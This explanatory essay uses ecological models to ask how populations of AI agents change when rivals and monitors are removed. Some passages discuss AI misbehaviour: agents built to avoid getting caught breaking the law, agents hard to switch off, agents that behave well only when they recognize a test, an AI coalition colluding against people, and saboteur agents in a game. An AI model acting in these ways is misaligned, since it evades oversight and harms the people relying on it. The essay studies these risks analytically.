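# What happens to populations of AI agents when rivals and monitors are removed

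## Agent populations and what limits them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. It usually runs on a language model and might write code, place trades or answer messages. An agent population is a group of agents that share an environment, such as a codebase, market or social network, and affect one another's results. In most such environments, other agents act as checks on an agent by limiting its growth, gains or choice of actions. For example, competitors take its customers, or monitors report it.

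Operators can remove rivals and monitors, and sometimes have good reason to, since monitors cost money and rivals duplicate work. Ecology seems to offer a warning against this, but the familiar story combines several processes that are distinct when written as equations. In that story, hunters kill off the wolves, the deer multiply until they have eaten everything, and then the deer starve. If agent populations behaved the same way, removing rivals and monitors would be dangerous, and keeping some hostile agents around might even be worthwhile.

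Large agent populations are recent. Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents from the network's first eight months. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a run in September in which about 10,000 agents worked simultaneously on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow and solved it 88 hours after the first agents were launched. That same month, the investing app Public began letting customers deploy agents that trade on prediction markets, where people bet on real-world events (Grigera Naón, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, 2026).

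The mathematics agents all served a single goal, whereas each trading agent serves its own customer, and its gain may be another agent's loss. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) count a population as a society only if every agent has an objective that it can pursue even against the other agents or the platform. They also require shared rules, independent decision-making, and a large population with sustained interaction, and in their view no existing system meets all four criteria. A planner, a coder and a reviewer building one program fail the first criterion, but traders meet it even if they all want the same thing, profit. So a result about a team of agents may not apply to a market of them, or vice versa.

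### Four kinds of limit

A rival competes for the same resource, customers or task. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an office marketplace in which agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees, with a $100 budget for each employee. The agents struck 186 deals, and their postings competed for other agents' attention. In one run, several buyers bid up a lab-grown ruby from an asking price of $60 to $65, so each buyer raised the price for the others. Anthropic notes that it did not make the setting especially competitive. Agents also compete for attention on Moltbook, where De Marzo and colleagues found that a ten-hour-old post draws new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

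Predators gain by harming others. Animal predators eat their prey, and the nearest equivalents among AI agents are fraudsters and market manipulators. A rival does better when its competitors vanish, because it has the resource to itself, but a predator starves when its victims vanish. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of simulated trading agent: a rational arbitrageur (which profits from price differences), a herd-follower and a manipulator. Manipulators produced the fewest episodes of market stress, but theirs lasted longest. Herd-followers produced the most episodes, and theirs were the shortest. These results don't show how a market fares after the manipulators have gone.

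Monitors observe other agents and report or block what they do. A monitor that only keeps a log limits very little, so what matters is usually the monitor together with a sanction, a penalty after a violation. The arithmetic of deterrence is simple. Suppose a violation gains an agent g, a monitor catches it with probability p, and the penalty is F. The violation loses money on average when p × F is greater than g. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, the monitor has to catch more than one violation in four. (This assumes an agent that weighs costs in this way, which is a real assumption for one that runs on a language model.)

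In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Harry Law (2026) imagine a fleet of a hundred fishing boats that hears a warning of whales. Ninety turn back and ten go on to fill their holds. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back the next time, and argue that agents will face the same choice with no harbourmaster, fines or reputations to restrain them. Although invented, the example shows why sanctions could matter even to agents inclined to behave well, since without sanctions those that hold back lose out to those that don't.

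Sanctions can also hit the wrong agent. The AI Village is a long-running experiment in which agents share a group chat, email and documents; it has grown from four agents to 27. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a game there in which secret saboteurs had to slip a reference to an egg into shared code, and the group could vote suspects out. One agent, DeepSeek, mistook another agent's untidy indentation for a hidden message, and the group expelled that agent, GPT-5. On another occasion, the agents voted out Claude Code after a technical failure and let the vote stand even after a human administrator explained the failure the next day. Monitors like these do constrain a population, but whom they punish depends only loosely on what its members have done.

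The remaining limit is finite resources, which constrain agents even when no other agent does anything. Even OpenAI, a very rich operator, was dividing limited resources among the several major open problems its agents were working on. When a smaller group solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the company moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes, which eventually took about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens (units of text) that the agents wrote. Company executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

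Access to a shared file can limit how many agents work productively together, even when computing power is plentiful. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, put many agents to work on one codebase. Willison (2026) dates the post to January, so these agents ran on models well behind the current ones. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two of them from taking the same task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. After Lin's team split the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out, hundreds could run on the same project.

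In ecology, an environment's carrying capacity is the largest population it can sustain. The Cursor case shows that for agents, this number depends heavily on how people organize the work.

Rivals, predators and monitors are checks that other agents supply and an operator can remove. The finite resource remains, so a population with no checks still reaches a limit, and it matters a good deal whether it slows down beforehand or hits the limit at full speed. Cursor removed one check, an "integrator" agent responsible for quality control and resolving conflicts, and the population did not get out of control. Lin reports that the integrator caused more bottlenecks than it solved, and that the workers could handle conflicts themselves. This is an engineer's account without measurements, and a judge agent still decided at the end of each cycle whether work should continue.

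### Measuring overshoot, homogenization and collapse

People who worry about unchecked populations usually have one of three outcomes in mind, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Overshoot is growth or consumption beyond what the environment can sustain, followed by decline. Its size is (peak − K)/K, where K is the carrying capacity. A population that peaks at 1,300 where the environment supports 1,000 has overshot by 30%. K has to be estimated independently of the population curve, for example from a computing budget or the rate at which a resource renews itself, because otherwise every rise and fall looks like an overshoot.

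Homogenization is a fall in the variety of strategies, models or behaviour. Simpson's index, which ecologists use for species, measures it well. Sort the agents into types, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the share of each type, and add up the squares of the shares. The sum is the chance that two agents drawn at random (putting the first back before drawing the second) are of the same type. Variety is one minus that sum:

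V = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … )

If ten strategies each have a tenth of the agents, the squares of their shares add up to 0.10, so V is 0.90. If one strategy then spreads to 91% of the agents and the other nine keep 1% each, V drops to 0.17, even though there are still ten strategies. The "effective number" of strategies, which is one divided by the sum of squares, falls from 10 to about 1.2. The choice of types matters as much as the formula. A thousand copies of one model have zero variety by model but may have a lot by behaviour, so a comparison before and after a removal has to use the same types both times.

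Agent populations can also homogenize when no rivals or monitors are removed. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents chose between two meaningless options, with no reward for agreeing, and came to agree (V is 0.5 for an even split between two options and 0 for full agreement). A study that finds agreement after removing rivals therefore needs a comparison group that kept its rivals.

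Collapse is the loss of most of a population, or of the shared resource or institution it depends on. "Most" means at least more than half, and a usable definition also specifies what to count and how long the loss must last. On Moltbook, for example, the weekly active population peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that. Judged by population alone, this is a collapse by almost any threshold. Yet the site still received around 10,000 new posts a day at the end of the period, and De Marzo and colleagues call the early burst a launch transient. They report no removal of rivals or monitors behind the decline. It would also be wrong to call the peak an overshoot, because there is no independent estimate of how many agents the site could sustain.

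Moltbook advertised more than 1.5 million registered agents, but only about 12% of them posted or commented in those months. The security firm Wiz, whose investigation De Marzo and colleagues cite, traced the registered accounts to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. If a few hundred of those people lose interest, tens of thousands of agents can become inactive together, for reasons that have nothing to do with the other agents.

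### A population with and without its predators

The standard model of growth under a finite resource is the logistic equation. If N is the size of the population, r its growth rate when it is small, and K the carrying capacity, then

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the rate at which N changes. When N is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does growth.

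Operators launch more agents when the existing ones prove worthwhile, and some agents launch others (the planners at Cursor could spawn sub-planners). So although agents do not breed, N can stand for the number of running agents and r for how quickly that number grows while resources are plentiful.

Now add P predators. Each removes prey at a rate aN, turns a fraction e of what it catches into new predators, and dies or drops out at rate m:

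dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP

dP/dt = eaNP − mP

Suppose r = 1, K = 1000, a = 0.01, e = 0.1 and m = 0.2. The predator population is steady when its gains match its losses (eaN = m), which gives N = 0.2/0.001 = 200. The prey population is steady when r(1 − N/K) = aP. At N = 200 the left side is 0.8, so P = 80. The equilibrium is 200 prey and 80 predators, in an environment with room for 1,000 prey.

Removing the predators eliminates the second equation and the last term of the first, leaving only the logistic equation. The prey then grow from 200 to about 405 after one unit of time, 649 after two, 932 after four and 990 after six, and level off near 1,000. They cannot exceed that number because growth depends only on the current population size and falls to zero exactly at K. Ecologists call this rise a release. The population ends up about five times as large, which may be very unwelcome to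 anyone paying for it, but it neither overshoots nor collapses.

Removing the predators also eliminates the swings that follow a disturbance in this system. When predators are present, extra prey feed extra predators, which then cut the prey back too far. For the numbers above, one full swing takes about 16 units of time, and each swing is about a fifth the size of the one before.

Rivals limit the population in much the same way. The usual model includes them in the bracket, which becomes 1 − (N + αM)/K, where M is the number of rivals and α is how much of the resource one rival uses compared with one member of the population. With 400 rivals and α = 0.5, the population settles at 800. If the rivals are removed, it rises to 1,000 and stays there.

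Removing a check lets a population grow, but the population overshoots only if its limit takes effect late or if it can run down the resource that sets the limit. In the familiar story about deer, they eat the plants that would have fed them the next year, so the carrying capacity, K, falls after they have multiplied.

### What a delay does

The logistic equation assumes that a population feels its own crowding at once. Real ones often respond to how crowded things were some time ago. An operator may cut the number of agents only when the bill arrives, for example. The delayed logistic equation puts this in by letting growth depend on the population τ units of time earlier:

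dN/dt = rN(t)(1 − N(t − τ)/K)

When the population N reaches the carrying capacity K, the bracketed term still reflects an earlier, smaller population, so N keeps growing. How far N overshoots K depends on rτ, the growth rate times the delay.

A short calculation gives the threshold for overshoot. If n is the gap between N and K, then near the carrying capacity the equation is approximately dn/dt = −r·n(t − τ). If the gap closes smoothly, shrinking like e^(−st) for some positive s, then sτ·e^(−sτ) = rτ. The left side never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. So if rτ is above 0.37, the gap cannot close smoothly, and the population overshoots K, falls below it, and settles through smaller and smaller swings.

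At rτ = π/2, about 1.57, the swings stop shrinking. (A gap that varies as cos(rt), with constant amplitude, then solves the simplified equation exactly.) Above that value, the population cycles indefinitely, and the swings quickly get larger as rτ rises. With r = 1, K = 1000 and a delay of 2, the population repeatedly peaks at around 3,000 and then falls below 100, even though there is no predator and the resource doesn't change.

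This matters for software because r can be very large. If a population of agents doubles every hour while resources last, r is about 0.69 per hour. Overshoot then begins at a delay of 32 minutes, and lasting cycles begin at about two and a quarter hours. An operator who checked spending once a day would be far past both thresholds. The equation is a heavy simplification, and many operators have a protection that deer lack, a hard quota that immediately blocks any new agent above a set number, such as 1,000. A quota acts without delay and a budget review acts after a long one, so on this reasoning the difference between them could matter more for overshoot than whether the population has any rivals.

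Simulations that run in rounds have a built-in delay. If the population updates once per round, so that the new N is N + rN(1 − N/K), it can overshoot K when r exceeds 1 per round, and it cycles indefinitely when r exceeds 2. With r = 1.5 and K = 1000, a population of 800 jumps to 1,040 in one round. An experimenter who sees agents overshoot should check whether shorter rounds remove the effect before attributing it to the absence of predators.

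### The paradox of enrichment

In the example with 200 prey, the predator population stabilized after a disturbance, but this does not always happen. In 1971 the ecologist Michael Rosenzweig used a set of predator–prey models to show that giving the prey more food can destabilize both populations, an effect now known as the paradox of enrichment.

The extra ingredient is a limit on how fast predators can eat. If each catch takes some handling time h, a predator's intake is aN/(1 + ahN) instead of aN, so it levels off when prey are abundant. With h = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the resting point moves to 250 prey and about 94 predators, and it is stable. Raising K, the number of prey the environment can feed, doesn't change the prey's resting number, which depends only on what the predators need to break even. The extra food supports more predators instead. But once K passes 1,500,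 the resting point becomes unstable and the populations cycle. Prey outgrow predators that are already eating as fast as they can, the predators slowly increase until they deplete the prey, and then they starve and the cycle repeats. The richer the environment, the closer both populations come to zero in the troughs, where a little bad luck could wipe out either one.

Experimental support for the effect comes mainly from small laboratory systems, and field evidence is limited. Several known factors can prevent the effect, including inedible prey, places for prey to hide, and interference among predators when they become numerous. Where the effect does occur, the link between predator and prey causes the instability. Removing the predators from such a system ends the cycles, and the prey population rises to K and stays there.

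## Three views of what keeps an agent population stable

Removing a check changes a population only if that check was limiting it. Ecologists have argued for decades about what limits animal populations, and people who write about AI agents now disagree along similar lines. Some think other agents are the main limit, so removing rivals and monitors is dangerous. Others think resources, fixed rules and the agents' own dispositions decide the outcome, so removing rivals changes little. Still others think rivalry itself causes the trouble, so ending it might help. Several of the writers below hold parts of more than one view.

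### Other agents hold a population in check

The ecological version of this view comes from Hairston, Smith and Slobodkin (1960). In *Community Structure, Population Control, and Competition*, they asked what limits populations in nature and based their answer on general observations that they expected other ecologists to accept. Ecologists now call their answer the green world hypothesis because it relies heavily on the fact that most plants on land go uneaten.

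"Community Structure, Population Control, and Competition" divides living things into four groups by how they feed: plants, herbivores, predators (including parasites) and decomposers, which break down dead matter. Fossil fuel builds up far more slowly than plants capture energy, so decomposers must consume nearly all dead matter, and food therefore limits them as a group. Plants on land are mostly abundant and intact. Since neither herbivores nor storms destroy much of them, they must be limited by a shortage of light, water or minerals.

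Herbivores can strip the vegetation when there are enough of them, as rodent plagues and insect outbreaks show, but they seldom do. They therefore seldom run short of food, so something else must keep their numbers below what the plants could feed. Hairston and colleagues consider weather and predators, and reject weather on the evidence of invasive species. An insect introduced from another country sometimes defoliates a forest that the hundreds of native herbivores there never strip. If weather limits herbivores, the newcomer must have escaped that limit at once by luck, when the natives had failed to escape it after very long exposure. Predators explain the outbreak better, since the newcomer may have left its enemies behind.

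They also cite cases in which people removed predators. The best known was the Kaibab deer herd in Arizona, which depleted its food plants. In another, crews sprayed forests to kill caterpillars. The spray also killed the beetles that ate scale insects, but not the scale insects themselves, which then multiplied. But they admit that they lack "rigorous proof" that predators generally control herbivores. They argue by elimination and add some examples, so their argument depends on how complete their list of candidates is.

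In the 1960 argument, predators are the main check only on herbivores. Plants, predators and decomposers compete among themselves for resources. Food limits the predators because they keep herbivores scarce. An agent population resembles the herbivores only if other agents keep it well below the size that its computing budget would support. If the agents already use the whole budget, they resemble the predators, and the argument gives no reason to expect a surge when someone removes a monitor.

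The political scientist Elinor Ostrom became famous for studying common-pool resources, in cases that don't involve predation. These resources are shared stocks, such as fishing grounds and groundwater. Keeping people out of them is costly, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. *Governing the Commons* (1990) includes mainframe computers as an example, where users draw on processing time. A renewable stock lasts as long as people take from it, on average, no faster than it renews. But each user gains by taking a little more, and the loss falls on everyone.

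The standard theories solve this with an outsider, either a state or the owner of a firm. Ostrom collected cases in which users managed without an outsider by making their own rules, watching one another and punishing offenders. Monitoring and enforcement work better when insiders do them, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work. Under some arrangements, monitoring also takes almost no effort. Where farmers take turns at an irrigation canal, the next farmer is already waiting there and will notice if the current one runs over.

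Ostrom's account also suggests why cheating might spread once the monitors have gone. People hold back partly for the sake of future harvests. If others can destroy the stock anyway, she argues, even users who have held back for years begin to discount those harvests heavily. Suppose a stock of fish renews itself by 100 tonnes a year, and each of 100 boats takes one tonne with restraint or three without it. If ten boats abandon restraint, the catch rises to 120 tonnes. If the other ninety then do the same, it rises to 300 tonnes and the stock won't last long. Removing monitors could therefore have a much larger effect than the initial number of cheats would suggest.

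David Brin, a science-fiction author, wants AIs to check one another in this way. In *can dumb apes plan for future ai* (2023), he argues that fair competition under rules is the only thing that has ever limited cheating, though imperfectly. His examples are markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. To extend this competition to AIs, he wants the most capable systems to be separate individuals, since systems under one corporation or government cannot be rivals. He also wants to reward AIs that expose the faults of others, perhaps with memory and processing power.

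More recently, Brin (2026) has suggested why powerful AIs might want such an arrangement themselves. People have found no sign of other civilizations, and Brin suspects that most of them became pyramids of power, in which everyone thinks alike, and then stagnated. AIs that reached the same conclusion would create many types of AI, different enough to check one another. This is speculation about minds that do not exist yet. His proposal also depends heavily on variety, because a thousand copies of one model may share the same blind spots and so miss one another's mistakes.

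Brin pictures his AIs competing "politely, and under civil rules". A post on the forum LessWrong, *friendlier ai through politics*, reasonably objects that AIs that refrain from using force on each other are already friendly, so somebody must have solved the hard problem of making them friendly before the rivalry starts. Brin agrees that competition needs referees, and the human arenas on his list all have them, but it is much less clear who could referee AIs more capable than any person. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the most likely outcome is that a few platforms will act as referees, each governing its own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer something closer to how markets work, with different institutions holding different powers.

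### Resources, rules and dispositions decide the outcome

White (1978), in *The importance of a relative shortage of food in animal ecology*, proposed that many animals, perhaps most, are limited mainly by a shortage of nitrogen-rich food for their very young. If so, Hairston and colleagues could not infer from green plants that herbivores have enough to eat, because a hillside covered in leaves can still offer too little of what newborn animals need. Weather also matters, because it can change how nutritious the plants are, which affects herbivores and the animals that eat them. White describes such populations as "limited from below" rather than "controlled from above", and ecologists call the two ideas bottom-up and top-down control.

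Predators limit a population only if they leave fewer animals than the food supply can support, so removing them may make no difference even if they kill many animals. Suppose that herbivores bear 1,000 young and there is enough good food for 200. If predators kill 500, the other 500 compete for the food and 200 survive. Without predators, all 1,000 compete and 200 still survive. But if predators kill 900, the remaining 100 all find enough to eat, and removing the predators doubles the number of survivors.

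The same calculation applies to agents. If an operator has computing power for 200 agents and a monitor rejects 500 of every 1,000 requests to launch one, 200 agents will run with or without the monitor. The scarce resource may also be something other than computing power. At Cursor it was access to a shared file, and agents stalled with computing power to spare, much as White's animals go hungry among plenty of leaves.

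However, the monitor may have affected *which* 200 agents ran. If it had been rejecting fraudulent ones, removing it would leave the population the same size but worse behaved. Bottom-up control only explains how many agents run, so anyone who thinks monitors are unnecessary needs a further argument about how those agents behave.

One view is that designers can make bad actions impossible in advance. An agent may weigh the gain from cheating against the chance of a penalty, but it can't cheat if the environment doesn't offer the action. However, designers can block only the actions they think of. *When “Agentic” Goes Rogue* (2026) makes a related case from the older field of multi-agent systems, which studied interacting software agents long before language models. It argues that useful systems of agents work because roles, norms, protocols, incentives and institutions structure what the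 agents do, while systems that leave coordination to emerge naturally are brittle or harmful. This is only partly a case against monitors, since a protocol may enforce itself but a norm often needs someone to notice violations.

Another argument is that well-trained agents would behave well unwatched. Ostrom gives a human precedent in communities with strong shared norms, where people do not even consider many of the wrongs they could profit from, so modest monitoring is enough. Where few people share such norms, everyone has to expect cheating, and monitoring can take so many resources that the arrangement stops being worthwhile. Ostrom still thinks monitoring is necessary where norms are strong, because every group has members who ignore them, and a large enough gain tempts even those who are committed to them.

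Software developers might be able to go further than any human community. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes an artificial conscience, a separate module that assesses an agent's possible actions and eliminates the unacceptable ones. It would work whether or not anyone was watching, as long as the agent could not disable it. A developer who built a working one could copy it into every agent, which nobody can do with a human conscience.

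Copying also multiplies mistakes. If agents go wrong independently, and one in a thousand does, a population of 10,000 contains about ten bad agents, which may be tolerable depending on how much damage each can do. If all 10,000 are copies of one model with a hidden flaw, they may all go wrong in the same circumstances, and testing might not reveal the flaw. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software changed how the engine ran during emissions tests. An agent that could recognize a test might likewise behave well only until its release.

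Bariach and Law accept that safer agents generally make for a safer environment, but argue that well-behaved agents can still interact badly, and that no environment will contain only well-behaved agents. They use the term "unruly swarms" for populations whose behaviour nobody can predict from the individual agents. In their fishing example, the captains who heed the whale warning lose out by doing so. Good dispositions therefore seem most likely to keep a population stable when one operator controls every agent, as in OpenAI's mathematics run, and least likely in an open market.

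### Rivalry is itself the danger

Hendrycks does not expect good dispositions to survive competition. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads the agent's own design, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and gives the example of AIs that automate a task and leave many people jobless, perhaps without knowing what a human is.

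Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection, none of which requires genes or breeding: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Agents plausibly meet all three, because companies customize them differently, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others.

In his view, the less scrupulous design often spreads. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent can do everything the first can, plus some illegal things that will occasionally be profitable. Competitors then copy the more profitable agent. Similarly, an agent that operators find awkward to switch off will tend to outlast one they can remove easily.

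The speed of the process follows from the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites because it describes how a trait spreads without mentioning biology. Let z be 1 for an agent with loose constraints and 0 for a strict one, and let w be the number of copies that an agent leaves in the next round. If every copy has the same constraints as its original, the change in the share of loose agents over one round is

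Δp = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where p is their share, w̄ is the average number of copies, and the covariance measures how far leaving more copies goes together with being loose. Now start with the proportions in the fishing fleet, 10% loose and 90% strict, and let each loose agent leave 10% more copies than a strict one. The loose share rises to only 10.9% after one round, but it passes half after 24 rounds and 90% after 47. Nobody has to want this result. A round might last months if companies have to release new products, or minutes if agents can copy and modify themselves.

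Monitors can reverse the process. If fines and shutdowns leave the loose agents with 5% fewer copies per round than the strict ones, instead of 10% more, their share falls from 10% to about 3% in 24 rounds. Competition spreads the behavior that produces the most copies, and monitors affect which behavior that is, so someone can accept Hendrycks's argument and still want a great deal of policing.

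Hendrycks argues that competition among people can keep them from selecting agents for good behaviour, even though they choose which agents to copy, as dog breeders choose which dogs to mate. His example is the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are much harder to understand, and he thinks competition drove the change. A company that insisted on strict constraints might lose its customers.

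Hendrycks also describes a fictional laboratory, OpenMind, that avoids this pressure. It discovers how to build human-level AI, sells it at a reasonable price and comes to dominate the field, so its trustworthy researchers can make every AI benevolent. Hendrycks considers the story highly improbable, but it shows how removing rivals could help, because an operator without competitors can be careful without falling behind. The story is also close to what Brin fears most, one organization controlling all the powerful AIs. The two writers seem to differ mainly over whether it is harder to keep a monopoly trustworthy or to keep competition within its rules.

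Rivalry can also do harm without changing the agents at all, by using up what they are competing for. Hendrycks points to evolutionary arms races, in which animals develop claws and shells against each other and often end up no better off than their ancestors. A standard model of contests, due to the economist Gordon Tullock, gives an idea of how large such waste could be. Several agents compete for a reward R, and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. An agent that spends x while the others spend S between them can expect

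R·x/(x + S) − x

The best x is the one at which another dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of expected reward, which means R·S/(x + S)² = 1. If n agents all spend the same amount, S is (n − 1)x, so each spends R(n − 1)/n² and together they spend R(n − 1)/n. Two agents competing for $100 spend $50 in total, while ten spend $90, which leaves a combined expected gain of only $10.

Whether this spending is a loss depends on where it goes. When buyers in Anthropic's office marketplace bid up the price of a ruby by $5, the seller gained the extra $5 that the winning buyer paid, but nobody would gain the money if agents spent it on sabotaging one another.

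Cooperative AI studies how AI systems and people can reach outcomes that are better for everyone involved, and one of its central concerns is conflict that destroys value. Salib and Goldstein (2026) raise a version of this concern about humans and AIs. They use game-theoretic models to argue that current law would probably trap the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's best move, whatever the other does, would be to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would be very destructive.

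For illustration, suppose peace is worth 6 to each side and open conflict is worth 2. If only one side attacks, it gets 8 and its victim gets 0. Attacking is better whether the opponent stays peaceful (8 rather than 6) or attacks (2 rather than 0). So both sides attack and get a total of 4, when peace would have given them 12.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs some basic legal rights, including the rights to make contracts and hold property, as corporations can. In the example, if trade under such contracts raised the value of peace to 9 for each side, attacking a peaceful partner would no longer be the better choice. An attack would still be the best response to an expected attack, so the two sides would need some reason to trust each other. In a dilemma like this, each side is tempted to eliminate the other, and the proposal is valuable because it could make that unnecessary. People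 who worry about conflict may therefore want to end the rivalry without removing either side.

One of Hendrycks's own proposals resembles mutual monitoring. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that early humans resisted domination by banding together against anyone who tried to take control. Hendrycks suggests that cooperating AIs, with human help, could do the same to a power-seeking AI, a coalition he calls an AI Leviathan. It would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if its members colluded against people. Brin's rival AIs have a reason to expose one another because they compete, which might make collusion less likely. A Leviathan's members must cooperate to be effective, and their ability to do so also makes collusion possible.

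### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence could help to answer.

If Hairston and colleagues are right, removing predators in the wild should make herbivores more numerous and harm plants. If White is right, herbivore numbers should change little unless the supply of good food changes too. Researchers cannot tell which view is right from a single case, such as the Kaibab deer, without a comparable place that kept its predators, because a run of good years for plants would also increase the herd. They also need to measure the plants, since a larger herd does not by itself show that the vegetation is worse off.

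**Do such results hold for software?** Each argument relies on conditions that agents may not meet. The argument that weather doesn't keep populations in check assumes that native species have had a very long time to adapt, but an operator can change an agent's environment overnight. Ostrom's farmers and fishers live near one another for years and feel ashamed when they break a promise, while an agent might run for ten minutes and never meet the same counterpart again. Hendrycks's argument needs only variation, inheritance and different rates of spread, so it applies to software more easily in theory. But its strength depends on how operators decide which agents to keep. An operator who kept only the agents that passed a strict audit would be selecting for something quite different from profit.

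The three views differ on what would happen if these checks were removed. If other agents are the main limit on a population, we would expect overuse of resources and perhaps collapse. Brin would also expect uniformity. If resources are the main limit, as in the bottom-up account, a population that had already reached that limit would hardly change. If rivalry is the danger, ending it could reduce overuse, because agents would no longer need to grab a resource before someone else did.

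Uniformity is particularly easy to misjudge because deleting every competitor of a different type makes a population more uniform by definition. The informative test is whether the remaining agents become more or less uniform afterwards. The result also depends on when the experiment ends. In the example with strict and loose agents, variety (V) rises from 0.18 to 0.5 as the loose type becomes equally common, then falls towards zero as it takes over. An experiment would show that competition had increased variety if it stopped after 24 rounds, but reduced it if it ran for 100.

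Brin's reasoning suggests that adding adversarial agents should make a system more stable if the adversaries are independent and gain by exposing real faults. People who trust training and fixed rules might use adversaries to find weaknesses before release, then see little reason to keep them. Hendrycks's argument suggests that if agents survive by evading an adversary, the population may fill up with agents that are good at evasion. But an operator, unlike nature, can limit an adversary's powers or switch it off. Keeping an adversary makes sense only if it prevents more damage than it causes, and finding that out requires running the same system without it.

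## What happened when predators were removed in nature

In June 1963, the ecologist Robert Paine began removing starfish from a stretch of rocky shore at Mukkaw Bay in Washington State. He kept a strip about eight metres long and two metres high free of them, and left the shore beside it alone for comparison. Ecologists have seldom removed a predator in such a controlled experiment. Most of the evidence about larger animals comes from places where hunters or floods had already removed the predators, and researchers had to work out afterwards what else had changed.

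### Starfish, mussels and bare rock

The animals and seaweeds on this shore compete mainly for rock to live on. Paine (1966) proposed in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* that more species can live in a place when predators stop any one species from monopolizing what the others need. By September, acorn barnacles had taken 60 to 80% of the space in the cleared strip. By the following June, small, fast-growing mussels and goose barnacles were crowding out the acorn barnacles. Nearly all the seaweeds were disappearing for lack of room, and the chitons and larger limpets that browse there moved away. The strip went from 15 species to eight, while the shore beside it looked the same.

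Some of the species that suffered had never been food for the starfish. A sponge and the sea slug that eats it were crowded off the rock. The starfish had protected them indirectly, by eating the mussels and barnacles that would otherwise have covered it. Paine later coined the term keystone species, which ecologists now use for a species whose effect on its community is much larger than expected from its numbers.

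The snail *Thais*, which also eats barnacles, did not make up for the missing starfish, even though it became 10 to 20 times as dense in the cleared strip. Paine thought the snails had slowed the mussels, but he saw no effect on the number of species. A snail bores into one barnacle at a time and leaves the empty shell on the rock, whereas a starfish can pull off 20 to 60 at once and leave a clearing where something else can settle.

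Paine had one cleared strip and one comparison strip, and the community was still changing when he published. A more important limitation was that he counted only the species that occupy the rock itself. Other species live in thick mussel beds, where they grow on the shells, burrow in the mud underneath or move about in the gaps. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, give figures for Tatoosh Island, also in Washington. With starfish present, 15 to 18 species occupy the rock directly, and there are about 45 in all. Without starfish, the number on the rock falls to about eight, but the total rises above 300.

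Removing the predator therefore halves the variety of species competing for rock but multiplies the variety of the whole community by more than six. Ecologists mostly cite Paine for the claim that predators increase diversity. According to Lafferty and Suchanek, about 1% of the papers that cite him mention that he counted only the species occupying the rock.

Removing a grazer can have a similar effect. When researchers removed sea urchins from shallow water in Torch Bay, Alaska, a dense and diverse growth of kelp (large brown seaweed) appeared within a year. In the second year, one species became dominant and diversity fell. An experiment that ended after the first year would have shown only the increase in diversity.

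### Urchins, monkeys and ants

Sea otters eat urchins, which can destroy kelp forests. Fur hunters had wiped out the otters in most of their range by the early twentieth century, and by the 1970s otters lived around only some of the western Aleutian Islands. In *Sea otters*, Estes and Palmisano (1974) compared Amchitka, which had otters, with Attu and Shemya, which did not. They concluded that otters limit urchins and other grazers, and that without otters, grazing increases until it destroys the kelp. This is one of the best-known examples of a trophic cascade, in which a change in predators affects their prey and, through the prey, what the prey eat.

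Estes and Palmisano did not remove any otters, and the three islands could differ in other ways. The Torch Bay work makes their explanation more convincing because it tests the links separately. Kelp grew when people removed the urchins, and the seaweeds also changed rapidly where people had recently reintroduced otters.

A hydroelectric dam in Venezuela flooded a valley to form the Lago Guri reservoir, turning hilltops into forested islands. The smallest islands, at less than a hectare, could not support animals that prey on vertebrates. In *Ecological Meltdown in Predator-Free Forest Fragments*, John Terborgh and colleagues (2001) found rodents, howler monkeys, iguanas and leaf-cutter ants there at 10 to 100 times their density on the nearby mainland. Seedlings and saplings of the canopy trees were scarce. Because adult trees live a long time, much of the damage would show only as they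 died.

These densities are hard to reconcile with the bottom-up view that food limits most herbivores, since the islands supported far more of them per hectare than the mainland did. But the flood also trapped the animals. Mainland monkeys can move on when they run short of good leaves, but monkeys on a half-hectare island have to stay and keep eating. Terborgh's team could not separate the effects of losing predators from the effects of confinement, because the rising water caused both.

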